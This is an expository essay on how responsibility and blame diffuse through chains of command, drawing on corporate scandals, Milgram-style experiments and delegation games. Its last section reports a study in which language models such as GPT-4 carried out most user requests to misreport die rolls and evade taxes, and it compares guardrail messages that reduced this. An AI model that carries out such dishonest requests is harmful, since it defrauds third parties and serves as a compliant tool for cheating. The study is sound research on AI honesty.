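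Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's division of labour and reporting rules scatter knowledge, so that nobody sees the whole problem even when no one is avoiding or concealing anything. At Wells Fargo, the personnel department had extensive records of sales violations but no means of combining them. Lawyers handled individual lawsuits, and auditors checked whether controls worked without asking why employees cheated. GE's conspirators, by contrast, hid what they were doing. Time reported that a former marketing manager told the senators he had gone to "great lengths" to avoid being caught.

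The warnings that did reach executives are a test of Vaughan's explanation, because if structure alone had kept them ignorant, a clear warning should have made a difference. In 1957 Jerry Page, an employee in GE's switchgear business, wrote to Cordiner that the business was fixing prices. Page was right, but his managers persuaded Cordiner that the evidence was innocent and that Page had psychological problems. At Wells Fargo, newspaper articles in 2013 described abuses in Los Angeles, yet Stumpf continued to believe that a few bad employees were responsible. Scattered knowledge helps explain why the warnings came late or in pieces, but not why both men so willingly accepted reassurance from the people they should have been checking.

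### How rank and orders affect blame

In 1993, Hamilton and Sanders surveyed 602 people in and around Washington, 597 in Moscow and 600 in Tokyo to test how the public assigns blame in such cases (*Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, 1995). Hamilton had earlier studied reactions to My Lai with Kelman. Each respondent heard four stories about wrongdoing at work, involving toxic waste, a badly tested car, a dangerous drug and a newspaper that suppressed a story about pollution. The stories varied in whether the main character was a subordinate or a middle-level authority, and in whether he acted on his own, went along with a group or followed instructions from above. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 to 100.

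In the toxic waste story, a fertilizer factory dumps waste into a river to save money, and people downstream become ill. The table gives the average ratings.

| City | Foreman acting alone | Foreman under orders | Manager acting alone | Manager under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 91.7 | 73.2 | 89.7 | 85.1 |
| Moscow | 87.9 | 63.6 | 91.3 | 82.4 |
| Tokyo | 84.7 | 58.4 | 91.0 | 79.9 |

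Orders reduced the foreman's rating by 18 to 26 points, but the manager's by only 5 to 11. Orders also excused subordinates more than authorities in the car and drug stories, and going along with a group generally excused people less than obeying did. Neither kind of pressure made much difference in the newspaper story, perhaps because respondents regarded a reporter as a professional who makes his own decisions. The effects of rank and orders tended to be larger in Moscow and Tokyo, but Hamilton and Sanders were struck by how similar the three cities were.

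However, the manager told the foreman to dump waste in the river, whereas a vice president had only told the manager to take steps to save money. Hamilton and Sanders justify this difference by pointing out that orders really are more general higher up in organizations. But because the instructions differed, the survey cannot show whether people blamed the manager more because of his rank or because nobody had told him to pollute.

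That uncertainty matters for Wells Fargo. A banker who opened a false account ranked lowest in the hierarchy, but she had usually received a sales target, much as the manager in the story had received a demand for savings. If people excuse subordinates because of their low rank, they should be lenient with her, but if they excuse only those who received an explicit order, they should assign her most of the blame. A survey that gave the foreman the vague instruction and the manager the explicit one could help separate the two effects.

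### What the law can do

American law avoids some of these difficulties by holding the company liable. A company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a federal appeals court applied this rule to an antitrust offence even though the employee had disobeyed company policy and his manager's instructions. A written ban like Policy 20.5 therefore does not by itself protect the company, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a superior signalled that employees could ignore it.

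The main objection to company liability is that the punishment often misses the people who made the decision. Shareholders bear the cost, and customers and employees may bear some of it too. The criminal fines in the electrical case were small compared with the civil claims. Time's *Antitrust* reports that customers brought almost 2,000 suits and that one judgment required GE and Westinghouse to pay $16.8 million. Cordiner agreed to large settlements with GE's money and remained chairman. Defenders can answer that shareholders choose the board and should replace executives who cost them so much, but GE's shareholders cheered Cordiner when they had that chance in 1961.

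The doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court drew two requirements from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and he must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. An arrangement like the one Van Erben allegedly made with Cordiner therefore gives an executive less protection. An executive who strongly suspects price-fixing and tells his subordinates to keep the details from him could be as guilty as one who knew.

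But to prove wilful blindness, prosecutors have to show what the executive suspected, and complacency is not enough. If Cordiner sincerely believed the managers who explained away Page's letter, he was not wilfully blind. The directors described Stumpf as an optimist who refused to believe that the sales model was seriously impaired. Such optimism is a serious fault in a chief executive, but it would help his defence in court. Prosecutors must also show that the executive deliberately avoided learning the truth, and in a large company the ordinary reporting arrangements may keep someone ignorant without any such effort.

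A court can also require someone to take responsibility in writing before the next offence. The consent judgment in the Department of Justice's *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962) required the makers of turbine generators to submit sworn statements with their bids to government agencies, declaring that they had not colluded. Such statements, like the written findings that Congress later demanded for covert operations, make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had considered the question, but they do not stop a subordinate from lying to the person who signs.

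In *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite proposed using a company's own knowledge of who had done what. A court would require a company that had committed an offence to investigate itself, identify everyone responsible and discipline them. The company could avoid heavier punishment if the result satisfied the court, but the court would punish it severely if it protected the guilty or blamed the wrong people. The proposal addresses the problem Vaughan describes, because it gives the company a strong reason to put its scattered records together.

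Wells Fargo's directors ordered a similar investigation without a court's supervision. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews, searched more than 35 million documents and traced responsibility up to the chief executive. This supports Fisse and Braithwaite's claim that a company can find out a great deal about itself once it has to. The board had known for more than two years that sales practices were a problem, but it ordered the investigation only after a public scandal.

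The main objection to the proposal is that the people who control such an investigation may use it to find scapegoats. Fisse and Braithwaite rely on the court to prevent this, but a judge can reject a misleading report only if he has an independent way of knowing it is wrong. GE's two investigations in 1959 cleared everyone, and only witnesses with immunity showed that the findings were wrong. A judge who had seen Wells Fargo's disciplinary records in 2015 would have found hundreds of dismissals a year, all for real violations, and might well have concluded that the bank was dealing with the people responsible.

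## Experiments that place a person between the order and the act

At GE, Wells Fargo and My Lai, rank, pressure and vague wording all affected people at once, so it is hard to say how much the chain itself contributed. An experimenter can keep everything else the same and add one person between the order and the act. Psychologists have mostly used this method to ask whether someone who passes on an order, or helps with it, resists less than someone who carries it out. Economists have asked whether principals treat others worse, and suffer less for it, when somebody else acts on their behalf.

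### Helping and relaying

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) describes an experiment at Yale University that 40 volunteers believed was a study of learning. Milgram recruited the volunteers, men aged 20 to 50, through newspaper advertisements and direct mail, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*. An experimenter ordered each volunteer to give another man, the learner, increasingly severe electric shocks for his mistakes. The generator had 30 switches, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Twenty-six volunteers obeyed to the end, and 14 broke off.

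People usually quote the 65% rate, but Milgram described 18 variants of the experiment in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, according to Scientific American. Across 21 conditions with 740 participants, 43.6% went to the highest shock.

In one variation, an accomplice posing as another volunteer pressed the switches, while the real volunteer had a supporting task, such as reading out the test questions. Of the 40 real volunteers, 37 (92.5%) stayed to the end. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) cites this result in arguing that people judge harm more leniently when they cause it indirectly. The paper describes the volunteers as watching someone else implement their decision, but the experimenter made that decision. The volunteers gave no orders to the man at the switches, so the result is more about helping than relaying orders.

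In *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles in the Milgram Obedience Paradigm* (1974), Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann directly tested the effect of relaying orders by assigning Australian university students to one of two roles. A transmitter passed the experimenter's orders to the person at the generator, and an executant gave the shocks. The table shows how many obeyed to the end.

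| | Transmitters | Executants |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 68% | 40% |
| Women | 40% | 16% |
| All | 54% | 28% |

Obedience in Kilham and Mann's study was much lower than in Milgram's laboratory, but the gap between the roles was 26 percentage points, close to the 27.5 points between Milgram's helpers and the men who gave the shocks themselves. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reviewed later experiments and found that men and women generally obeyed at similar rates, except in Kilham and Mann's study. The sex difference in their results is therefore doubtful, but the difference between the roles appeared in both sexes.

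A transmitter is further from the victim than an executant is, but also closer to the experimenter, and either difference could explain the gap. In another of Milgram's variations, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed fully, and some told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. An order given from a distance may lose some of its authority, and the person who gave it may not find out that it was not followed.

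Other people could also reduce obedience. When two accomplices posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Company can therefore make resistance easier or harder, depending on what the other people do. At My Lai, a helper who saw Dursi keep his rifle down had a different example to follow from one who saw only Calley and Meadlo firing.

### Why the volunteers went on

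Milgram explained obedience as the result of an "agentic state", in which a person comes to see himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes. Like the obedient official in Bandura's account, he feels responsible *to* the authority but not *for* the acts it orders.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose a different explanation, engaged followership, in which people do harm because they identify with a leader and believe in his cause. These followers may show initiative in pursuing what they think he wants. With Joanne Smith, Haslam and Reicher apply the idea to Milgram's volunteers in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012). They argue that the volunteers identified with the experimenter and with science, but also to some degree with the learner and the ordinary community he belonged to.

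Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* describes how the three researchers tested whether identification could predict how obedience varied across Milgram's experiments. People read descriptions of the variants and estimated how strongly each one would make a volunteer identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in the variants where they expected volunteers to identify with the experimenter, and lower where they expected them to identify with the learner. This fits the theory, but the estimates came from people reading about the experiments decades later, not from the volunteers.

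When a volunteer in Milgram's experiment hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted replies to use in order. The second appealed to the needs of the experiment, and only the fourth was an unmistakable command: "You have no other choice, you must go on." When Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in a study published in 2009, nobody who heard the fourth reply carried on. Haslam and Reicher take this as a sign that people were cooperating with a project and balked at a bare order. But only the most reluctant people heard the fourth reply, since everyone else had already given in, so its failure may reflect their reluctance more than the effect of commands.

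Neither theory by itself explains why Milgram's helpers obeyed more than the men at the switches. Both groups took orders from the same experimenter, so both should have entered the agentic state. Engaged followership can explain the difference only with the added assumption that helpers identified less with the learner because they weren't the ones hurting him. The extra obedience seems to come from distance under either theory, and the two differ mainly over what that distance weakens.

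The dispute matters more when orders are vague, because a person in an agentic state should need instructions, whereas an engaged follower can work out what to do without them, like the "good soldiers" whom Tyler thought Kelman and Hamilton had overlooked. Milgram's procedure gave his volunteers little chance to show such initiative because the experimenter specified every step.

### Did they believe in the shocks?

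Some of the volunteers may have guessed that nobody was in pain. In a follow-up questionnaire, 56% told Milgram they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought he probably was. About 62% of those who had refused to continue had fully believed in the shocks, compared with 48% of those who obeyed to the end. Gina Perry and three colleagues found the same tendency in Milgram's unpublished records, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020).

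One explanation is that people who saw through the deception had no reason to stop, so 65% overstates how many would really have hurt someone. Another is that people who obeyed reported doubts afterwards because this made their conduct look better. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between them.

These doubts weaken the 65% figure more than the comparison between roles, since suspicious volunteers could have been in either group. The comparison would be weaker only if helpers were more suspicious than the men at the switches. That is possible, because a helper watching the accomplice at the generator had more attention to spare for the set-up.

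Later experimenters avoided the problem by using real shocks. In studies led by Emilie Caspar, every participant agreed in advance to receive mildly painful shocks, and the experimenters adjusted the strength to each person. Participants knew that the victim's pain was real, but they also knew that it was slight and that the victim had consented.

### How responsibility feels in each role

Caspar and colleagues tested whether the responsibility people lose when they follow orders passes to the person giving the orders. In their first experiment, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, executor and victim. In one condition, the commander watched while the executor chose freely whether to shock the victim, and the executor earned €0.05 per shock. In the other, the commander decided, the executor had to obey, and both earned €0.05 per shock. Each role had 60 trials per condition.

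The women rated their own responsibility at 89% on average as free executors, 81.5% as commanders, and 41% as executors under orders. The difference between the first two ratings was not statistically significant. The orders came from another student who would soon swap roles with them, so the drop under orders did not depend on the commander having special authority.

The second experiment repeated the design with 33 more women, but the commander now gave orders by pressing a key that displayed an instruction on the executor's screen. The executor could ignore the instruction in one condition and had to obey it in another. In a third, she had to obey whatever the screen showed, but a random process decided whether that was the instruction the commander had chosen. The table gives the average ratings, with a sum added for comparison.

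| Arrangement | Executor | Commander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor may ignore the order | 83% | 42% | 125 |
| The executor must obey | 37% | 90% | 127 |
| The executor must obey an order that may have changed | 36% | 64% | 100 |

The ratings are separate judgments and need not add up to 100. When the executor lost her freedom to refuse, however, her rating fell by 46 points and the commander's rose by 48, which suggests that responsibility moved from her to the commander. When chance could alter the order, the commander's rating fell by 26 points and the executor's did not rise to make up for it. The executors felt no more responsible for a garbled order than for an accurate one.

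Researchers also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an act and its effects, indirectly through time estimates, because people tend to judge the delay between an act and its effect as shorter when the act is voluntary. In the first experiment, a tone followed each key press, whether or not it delivered a shock, and the women estimated the delay. Executors who chose freely estimated 437 milliseconds on average, and those under orders estimated 487. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the order and 475 when they watched someone else choose. By this measure, commanders did not gain the sense of agency that executors lost.

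Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders report high responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. That may be right, but people can also feel responsible for a decision without the bodily sense of having pressed a key. In the first experiment, the commanders were timing another person's key press. When they timed their own in the second, their estimates still did not differ between conditions, but the delays were longer and more variable, which may have affected the measure. The time estimates are better evidence about the executors, whose sense of agency fell under orders in both experiments.

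In the first experiment, the women gave slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60 on average) than as free executors (29.2). In the second, they gave fewer as commanders (31.3) than as free executors (36.3). Caspar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which they thought of only after seeing the results. In the second experiment the victim could not see the commander's instruction, so she never knew whether the executor had followed an order or chosen to shock her. Free executors may have given more shocks because the victim could think the commander had ordered them. Darley and Latané would call this diffusion of blame, because the victim could not easily trace the choice to the executor.

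Neither experiment included someone who only relayed an order. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) added this role in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. They recruited 20 pairs, and each person spent part of the session as the victim and part in a brain scanner, giving orders to an executor. As commanders, participants decided for themselves whether to order a shock and earned €0.05 for each one. As intermediaries, they earned the same amount but had to relay the experimenter's orders, which called for a shock on half of the 60 trials. They could see the victim's hand twitch on a video screen.

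Intermediaries relayed an average of 24.6 of the 30 orders to give a shock, or 82%. When they could decide for themselves, the same people ordered a shock on about 41% of trials. Ten of the 40 participants sometimes refused to pass on a harmful order. Two others also reversed orders not to give a shock, and the researchers left these two out of the averages.

The participants rated their responsibility at 81% as commanders and 56% as intermediaries. Executors under orders in the earlier experiments reported only 37 to 41%, though the comparison is rough because their orders came from a fellow student. If it holds, a weaker sense of responsibility would not explain why intermediaries obey more than executors, and distance from the victim's pain would be a more plausible explanation.

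The brain scans give that explanation only limited support. Areas associated with empathy responded less strongly in intermediaries than in people from an earlier study who had freely chosen to give shocks themselves. But there was no clear difference between intermediaries and executors who were also under orders, which is the comparison needed to test the explanation. Only 23 scans were usable, partly because 12 participants had given too few shocks to measure, so the sample left out many of the most reluctant people. A second study, using scalp electrodes and time estimates, found no difference in the sense of agency between commanders and intermediaries.

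### Letting someone else be selfish

Economists usually study delegation with versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals played such a game repeatedly. Some principals divided the money themselves, while others had to hire an agent to divide it. In both cases, the principal kept whatever the recipient was not given. Agents earned more when more principals hired them, so a generous agent risked having no clients.

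Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could get a selfish division without asking for one, simply by choosing an agent whose past decisions had been profitable, while the agent could think of himself as serving his client. Wells Fargo's sales targets worked similarly.

Delegation does not always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to make the decision or pass it to an agent. Those who kept it gave the recipient less than the agents did. The most selfish principals may have kept the decision because they did not trust anyone else to be as selfish. Principals in the experiment by Hamman and his colleagues had little reason to worry about this, since they could replace an agent who gave too much away. Being able to choose a willing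 agent may therefore matter more than simply having an agent.

A principal's instructions can also influence an agent, for better or worse, even when the principal cannot enforce them. In the experiments of *Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026), principals offered agents a flat wage and set unenforceable targets. The agents then chose how hard to work and how much to give to, or take from, a third party. The targets included ethical constraints, yet on average the agents took more from the third party than they gave. Agents with more generous personalities did not give more, but the contract's terms systematically affected what agents did.

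### Who pays for a delegated decision

Unlike Hamman and his colleagues, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let receivers punish, and so could measure whom the receivers blamed. Students in Zurich played in groups of four: a principal, a delegate and two receivers. A fair division gave each player 5 points, and an unfair one gave the principal and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The principal could choose either division or leave the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it or pass it on.

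One randomly chosen receiver could then give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the other players, divided as he liked. The receivers decided how to punish each possible outcome before they knew which had occurred. The first two rows of the table show the average deductions in the main experiment, which had 144 players. The third row comes from a separate experiment in which the principal could delegate only to a computerized die with a known 40% chance of an unfair result.

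| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from the principal | Points taken from the delegate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| The principal delegated and the delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| The principal delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating reduced the principal's punishment by more than two thirds. Total punishment hardly changed, so the blame moved down the chain. When a die roll determined the outcome instead, the second player had done nothing and received little punishment, but the principal still escaped some of the blame. A principal who chose the unfair division himself in that version lost 4.64 points. The pattern of receivers' blame was somewhat like that of the commanders' feelings in Caspar's second experiment, in that it shifted when another person took over the decision and partly disappeared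 when the decision was left to chance.

The points show why delegation was attractive. A principal who chose the unfair division ended up with 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, and one who chose the fair division with about 4.80. After delegation, 40% of delegates were unfair and 60% fair. The principal's expected result was

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93.

So delegation paid better than either choice, and most of the gain went to the principal. When the delegate was unfair, the principal kept 7.69 points and the delegate 5.04, little more than the 4.80 the delegate would have received for being fair.

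Among principals, 17% delegated when receivers could not punish and 56% when they could, so avoiding punishment was clearly a strong motive. In a version with ten rounds and 96 players, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The receivers had plenty of time to notice what the principals were doing but kept punishing mainly the delegates.

Yet delegation did not make unfair divisions more common in the one-round game with punishment. When principals had to decide for themselves, 38% of groups had an unfair division. When they could delegate, the figure was 39%, with the principal choosing the unfair division in 17% of groups and the delegate in 22%. This result differs from Hamman's, perhaps because these principals could not choose their delegate.

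Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a numerical measure of responsibility. A player is responsible to the extent that his move raised the probability of the harm. Suppose a fraction α of principals choose the unfair division, a fraction δ delegate, and a fraction β of delegates are unfair. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair division is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and an unfair choice by the delegate then raises it to 1. If β is the larger of the first two numbers, the principal's share of the responsibility is

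(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ).

With the actual frequencies from the main experiment, the probability was about 0.39 at the start and 0.40 after delegation. This gives the principal a share of only 2%, whereas receivers assigned him about a quarter of the punishment. The measure is closer to the observed punishment in a version where the principal could only be fair or delegate. Delegation raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.64 in that version, giving him a share of 29%, and receivers assigned him 35% of the punishment. These figures assume that receivers knew how others would play, which they could only guess. In Bartling and Fischbacher's own analysis, the measure explained punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

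Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a case that such a measure cannot easily explain. In his game, a dictator could share $10 with a poorer recipient or take money from an intermediary. If the dictator took from the intermediary, the intermediary had another $10 to share with the recipient but had to keep at least as much as the dictator had taken. If the dictator took the full $10, the intermediary could give the recipient nothing. A fourth player watched every move and could punish only the dictator.

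Dictators who took all $10 in this way left the intermediary no choice, so they caused the recipient's loss as surely as those who simply kept the money. Observers still punished them less. Coffman argues that people judge an act more by the fairness of its direct consequences than by its overall fairness. Observers could not punish the intermediary, so Coffman's game cannot show whether the rest of the blame shifted to someone else or disappeared.

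According to an appendix by Coffman, participants played four rounds and took all four roles. The observers therefore had a chance to see the game from the recipient's side, though this does not seem to have removed the effect. In a separate study of charitable giving, intermediaries also reduced the reward that donors received, so a principal who wants credit for a good deed has reason to do it in person.

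### Indirect harm, alone and side by side

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), by Neeru Paharia and three colleagues, used stories instead of games. In one story, a pharmaceutical company sells a cancer drug that earns little but that patients badly need. Some readers learned that the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill, and others that it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Readers who saw only one version judged the first company more harshly when it raised the price itself, although patients paid $6 more per pill when it sold the drug.

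When readers compared both versions side by side, the judgment reversed, and they considered selling the drug the less ethical choice. Readers who saw only the indirect version probably focused on the buyer, which set the price, and the comparison probably made the effect on patients harder to overlook. Those readers are less likely to have excused the company because it could not have known what the buyer would charge, since readers of both versions were told no more about what the company knew and still blamed it more.

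This reversal suggests that people do not firmly believe that an intermediary reduces responsibility. They respond to whoever is most visible, and may correct themselves when something draws their attention to the rest of the chain. The public usually sees only one version of a real case. An inquiry such as Peers's cannot show what would have happened if Barker had given his orders to the soldiers in person, but it can compare his conduct with Calley's. The Americans who called Calley a scapegoat in 1971 had already made a similar comparison.

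### From one link to many

The evidence from these experiments is strongest on blame. Principals escaped much of their punishment in the games run by Bartling and Fischbacher and by Coffman, and Paharia's readers were lenient for a similar reason. Felt responsibility also falls, but chiefly among people who act on orders or relay them. People who give clear orders say they feel nearly as responsible as if they had acted themselves. The effect on conduct is less consistent. Milgram's helpers and Kilham and Mann's transmitters resisted less than the people who gave the shocks, and Hamman's principals left recipients with almost nothing. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, however, delegation did not make outcomes less fair.

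Nearly all of these chains had a single link, and the other person in it often could not refuse. Kilham and Mann's results suggest that a longer chain would be less obedient if both people in it could refuse. If a reluctant transmitter and a reluctant executant had worked together, the order would have taken full effect only if both obeyed. Assuming that they decided independently, the probability is 0.54 × 0.28, or about 0.15, which is lower than the executant's 0.28. An intermediary makes the chain more dangerous only if something else changes, for example if the principal can replace anyone who refuses, or if the executant is a machine that always obeys. With such a machine, the probability would be the transmitter's 0.54.

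Few of the orders in these experiments could lose precision as they were passed on. Milgram's experimenter named the next switch, and Caspar's intermediaries had only two buttons, so no one could forget a limit or misread a purpose. Bartling and Fischbacher's principals delegated a choice to someone with the same financial interest instead of giving an order, which is closer to setting a sales target than to Medina's briefing. An experiment on vague orders would have to let the intermediary reword the order and then record how the executor understood it.

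Research on delegated deception comes a little closer to this, because lying leaves more room for interpretation than pressing a shock button. In Sanjiv Erat's *Avoiding Lying* (2013), participants who could profit from deceiving someone had the option of leaving the decision to an agent, and a substantial share did. Delegating in this way means a principal can hope for a lie without asking for one.

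## An experiment on cheating through AI

Erat's participants could delegate a lie to another person. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people also delegate lies to machines, and how often the machines comply. The paper reports 13 experiments in four main studies. In the first two studies, participants instructed simple programs. In the other two, they wrote instructions for other people and for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

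### The die and the dial

Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. They all saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest person earned 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, and people tend to be more honest in this version of the task than when they roll a real die in private. In other research, cheating on the task predicted behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

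In Study 1, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a program. Some of those who delegated wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each face of the die. Others chose which of three sets of past reports would train the program. One set was honest, one was sometimes too high, and one contained only sixes. The rest set a goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and the program then changed rolls at random until their total matched the setting.

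Study 2, with 801 participants, used the same methods but made delegation voluntary. The table includes only the participants who delegated and those in the control groups who reported the rolls themselves.

| Method | Share honest | Study 1: people (95% confidence interval) | Study 2: people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 95% | 152 (90–98%) | 205 (93–99%) |
| Explicit rules | about 75% | 142 (67–81%) | 104 (67–84%) |
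| Choice of training data | about 50% | 150 (43–60%) | 103 (37–58%) |
| Goal on a dial | about 15% | 153 (8–19%) | 99 (10–25%) |

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, or of having others see them that way. Someone who writes a rule that turns a one into a six has made the lie explicit, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has not stated any false number and can tell himself that he only expressed a preference. Like Wells Fargo's sales targets, the dial sets a goal without specifying how to reach it.

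This explanation does not account for all the results. The researchers expected people who wrote explicit rules to be about as honest as people who reported the rolls themselves, since both had to state the lie. But about a quarter of the rule-writers cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported their own rolls. Cheating by rule may have been easier on the conscience because it took one decision for all ten rolls, while people who reported their own had to enter each false number. Or the rule-writers may have felt less involved because a program did the reporting.

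Honesty was nearly the same in Study 2, where people could choose whether to delegate, so being forced to delegate did not cause the cheating. About half delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had expected the dial and the training data to attract more people than the rules. Those who chose to delegate may have already wanted to cheat, but this cannot explain the result for the dial. Of the 200 people who could use the dial, 99 did, and about 84% of those cheated. Even if everyone else in the group was honest, about 42% of the group cheated. People were randomly assigned to this group, so it can be fairly compared with the control group, where 5% cheated.

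### Asking in one's own words

In Study 3, 390 people each wrote two short instructions for the die task, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot, and also reported ten rolls themselves. In Study 4, 695 people did the same in a tax game. They earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Afterwards the principals said which reports they had wanted, and the researchers used these answers to classify each request as honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest.

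People asked for little or no more cheating from machines than from other people. In the die task, principals asked for some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and the difference between human and machine agents was not statistically significant. In the tax game, principals wanted chatbots to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but significant difference. Independent readers who did not know the intended recipient saw no difference in either task.

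The agents themselves differed far more. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents for the die task and 869 for the tax game, and paid them for doing what the principal wanted. If the principal wanted ten sixes, an honest agent's reports matched the request only on the two rolls that were really sixes, and the agent gave up 40 of a possible 50 cents if that instruction was chosen for payment. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, gives the rates of compliance with fully dishonest requests, such as "please cheat for the maximum".

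| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent carried out more than 96% of the honest instructions. The researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions that principals had written for the other, without telling the agents, and the gap remained. Differences in how people phrased their requests to machines therefore did not cause it.

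The gap would increase cheating even if principals didn't request it more often. In Study 3, 55 of the 390 instructions to the chatbot (14%) sought full cheating. At the rates in the table, if 100 principals gave instructions, human agents would carry out about six of the 14 requests for full cheating and GPT-4 would carry out about 13.

Köbis and colleagues say the machines complied because they don't bear the moral cost that a human agent does. That describes how machines differ from people but doesn't explain why GPT-4 complied less often in the tax game. The researchers suggest that the models were more likely to be cautious about tax evasion because it is a familiar kind of wrongdoing. If so, a model's resistance depends partly on whether a request resembles misconduct covered in its training, and a principal could avoid that resistance by asking for something less familiar.

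Principals can also choose a dishonest agent without giving any instructions. In a supplementary study, principals chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, as Hamman's principals had preferred selfish ones. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### A limit that names the task

Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a written limit could stop the models from cheating. In January 2025 they ran GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024). Without an added limit, Llama carried out 79% of the 55 requests for full cheating in the die task, and the other three carried out 98%. On a larger set of 110 requests, which included those addressed to human agents, every model complied more than 82% of the time. In the tax game, with 145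 requests, every model complied more than 58% of the time.

The limits, which developers call guardrails, came in three versions. The first was a general reminder that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". The second was a specific reminder that reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The third was a prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see, or at the end of the principal's request.

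The prohibition worked best when it came at the end of the request. In the die task, it reduced the odds of compliance to less than a hundredth. Full cheating remained the most common response of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama under each of the other five combinations of wording and placement. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six. In the tax game, the prohibition at the end of the request was again the most effective and reduced the odds to about a seventeenth. The other two messages also led to mostly honest reports, except from Llama, but the specific reminder had no detectable effect when it was in the system prompt.

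The experiment does not establish why the prohibition was more effective. A general appeal leaves the model to work out whether reporting a three as a six breaks the principle, and whether the principle matters more than what the user wants. The specific reminder settles the first question but not the second. Since the reminder often failed, recognizing the lie was probably not the models' main difficulty. The prohibition leaves much less to interpretation because it names the act and rules it out.

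However, the prohibition was both more specific and more forceful than the general appeal, and the researchers did not test a forceful general rule, such as a ban on all dishonesty. The specific reminder worked poorly, which suggests that naming the task is not enough and that a blunt general ban might have worked nearly as well as the specific one.

The placement also makes the result less encouraging. At the end of the request, the prohibition looked like the principal's latest instruction, and a model that obeyed it may just have been following that instruction. The same readiness to obey had led it to cheat. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating. A company could insert one automatically, but it would have to foresee what users might ask for and write a separate prohibition for each task.

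In these experiments, people found it easier to obtain a lie when they could request it vaguely, and vague limits did little to prevent the lie. The most effective limit was the kind the foreman left off the job sheet.

### How well the explanation holds up

The design of the dial may account for part of its effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the share the researchers found. But random settings would have put only one in six of the dishonest participants at full profit, whereas between a third and a half of them chose full profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The results also held when the researchers analysed the reported totals instead of counting honest and dishonest people, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Some people who chose a middle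 position may still have seen it as a reasonable compromise and not as a request for lies.

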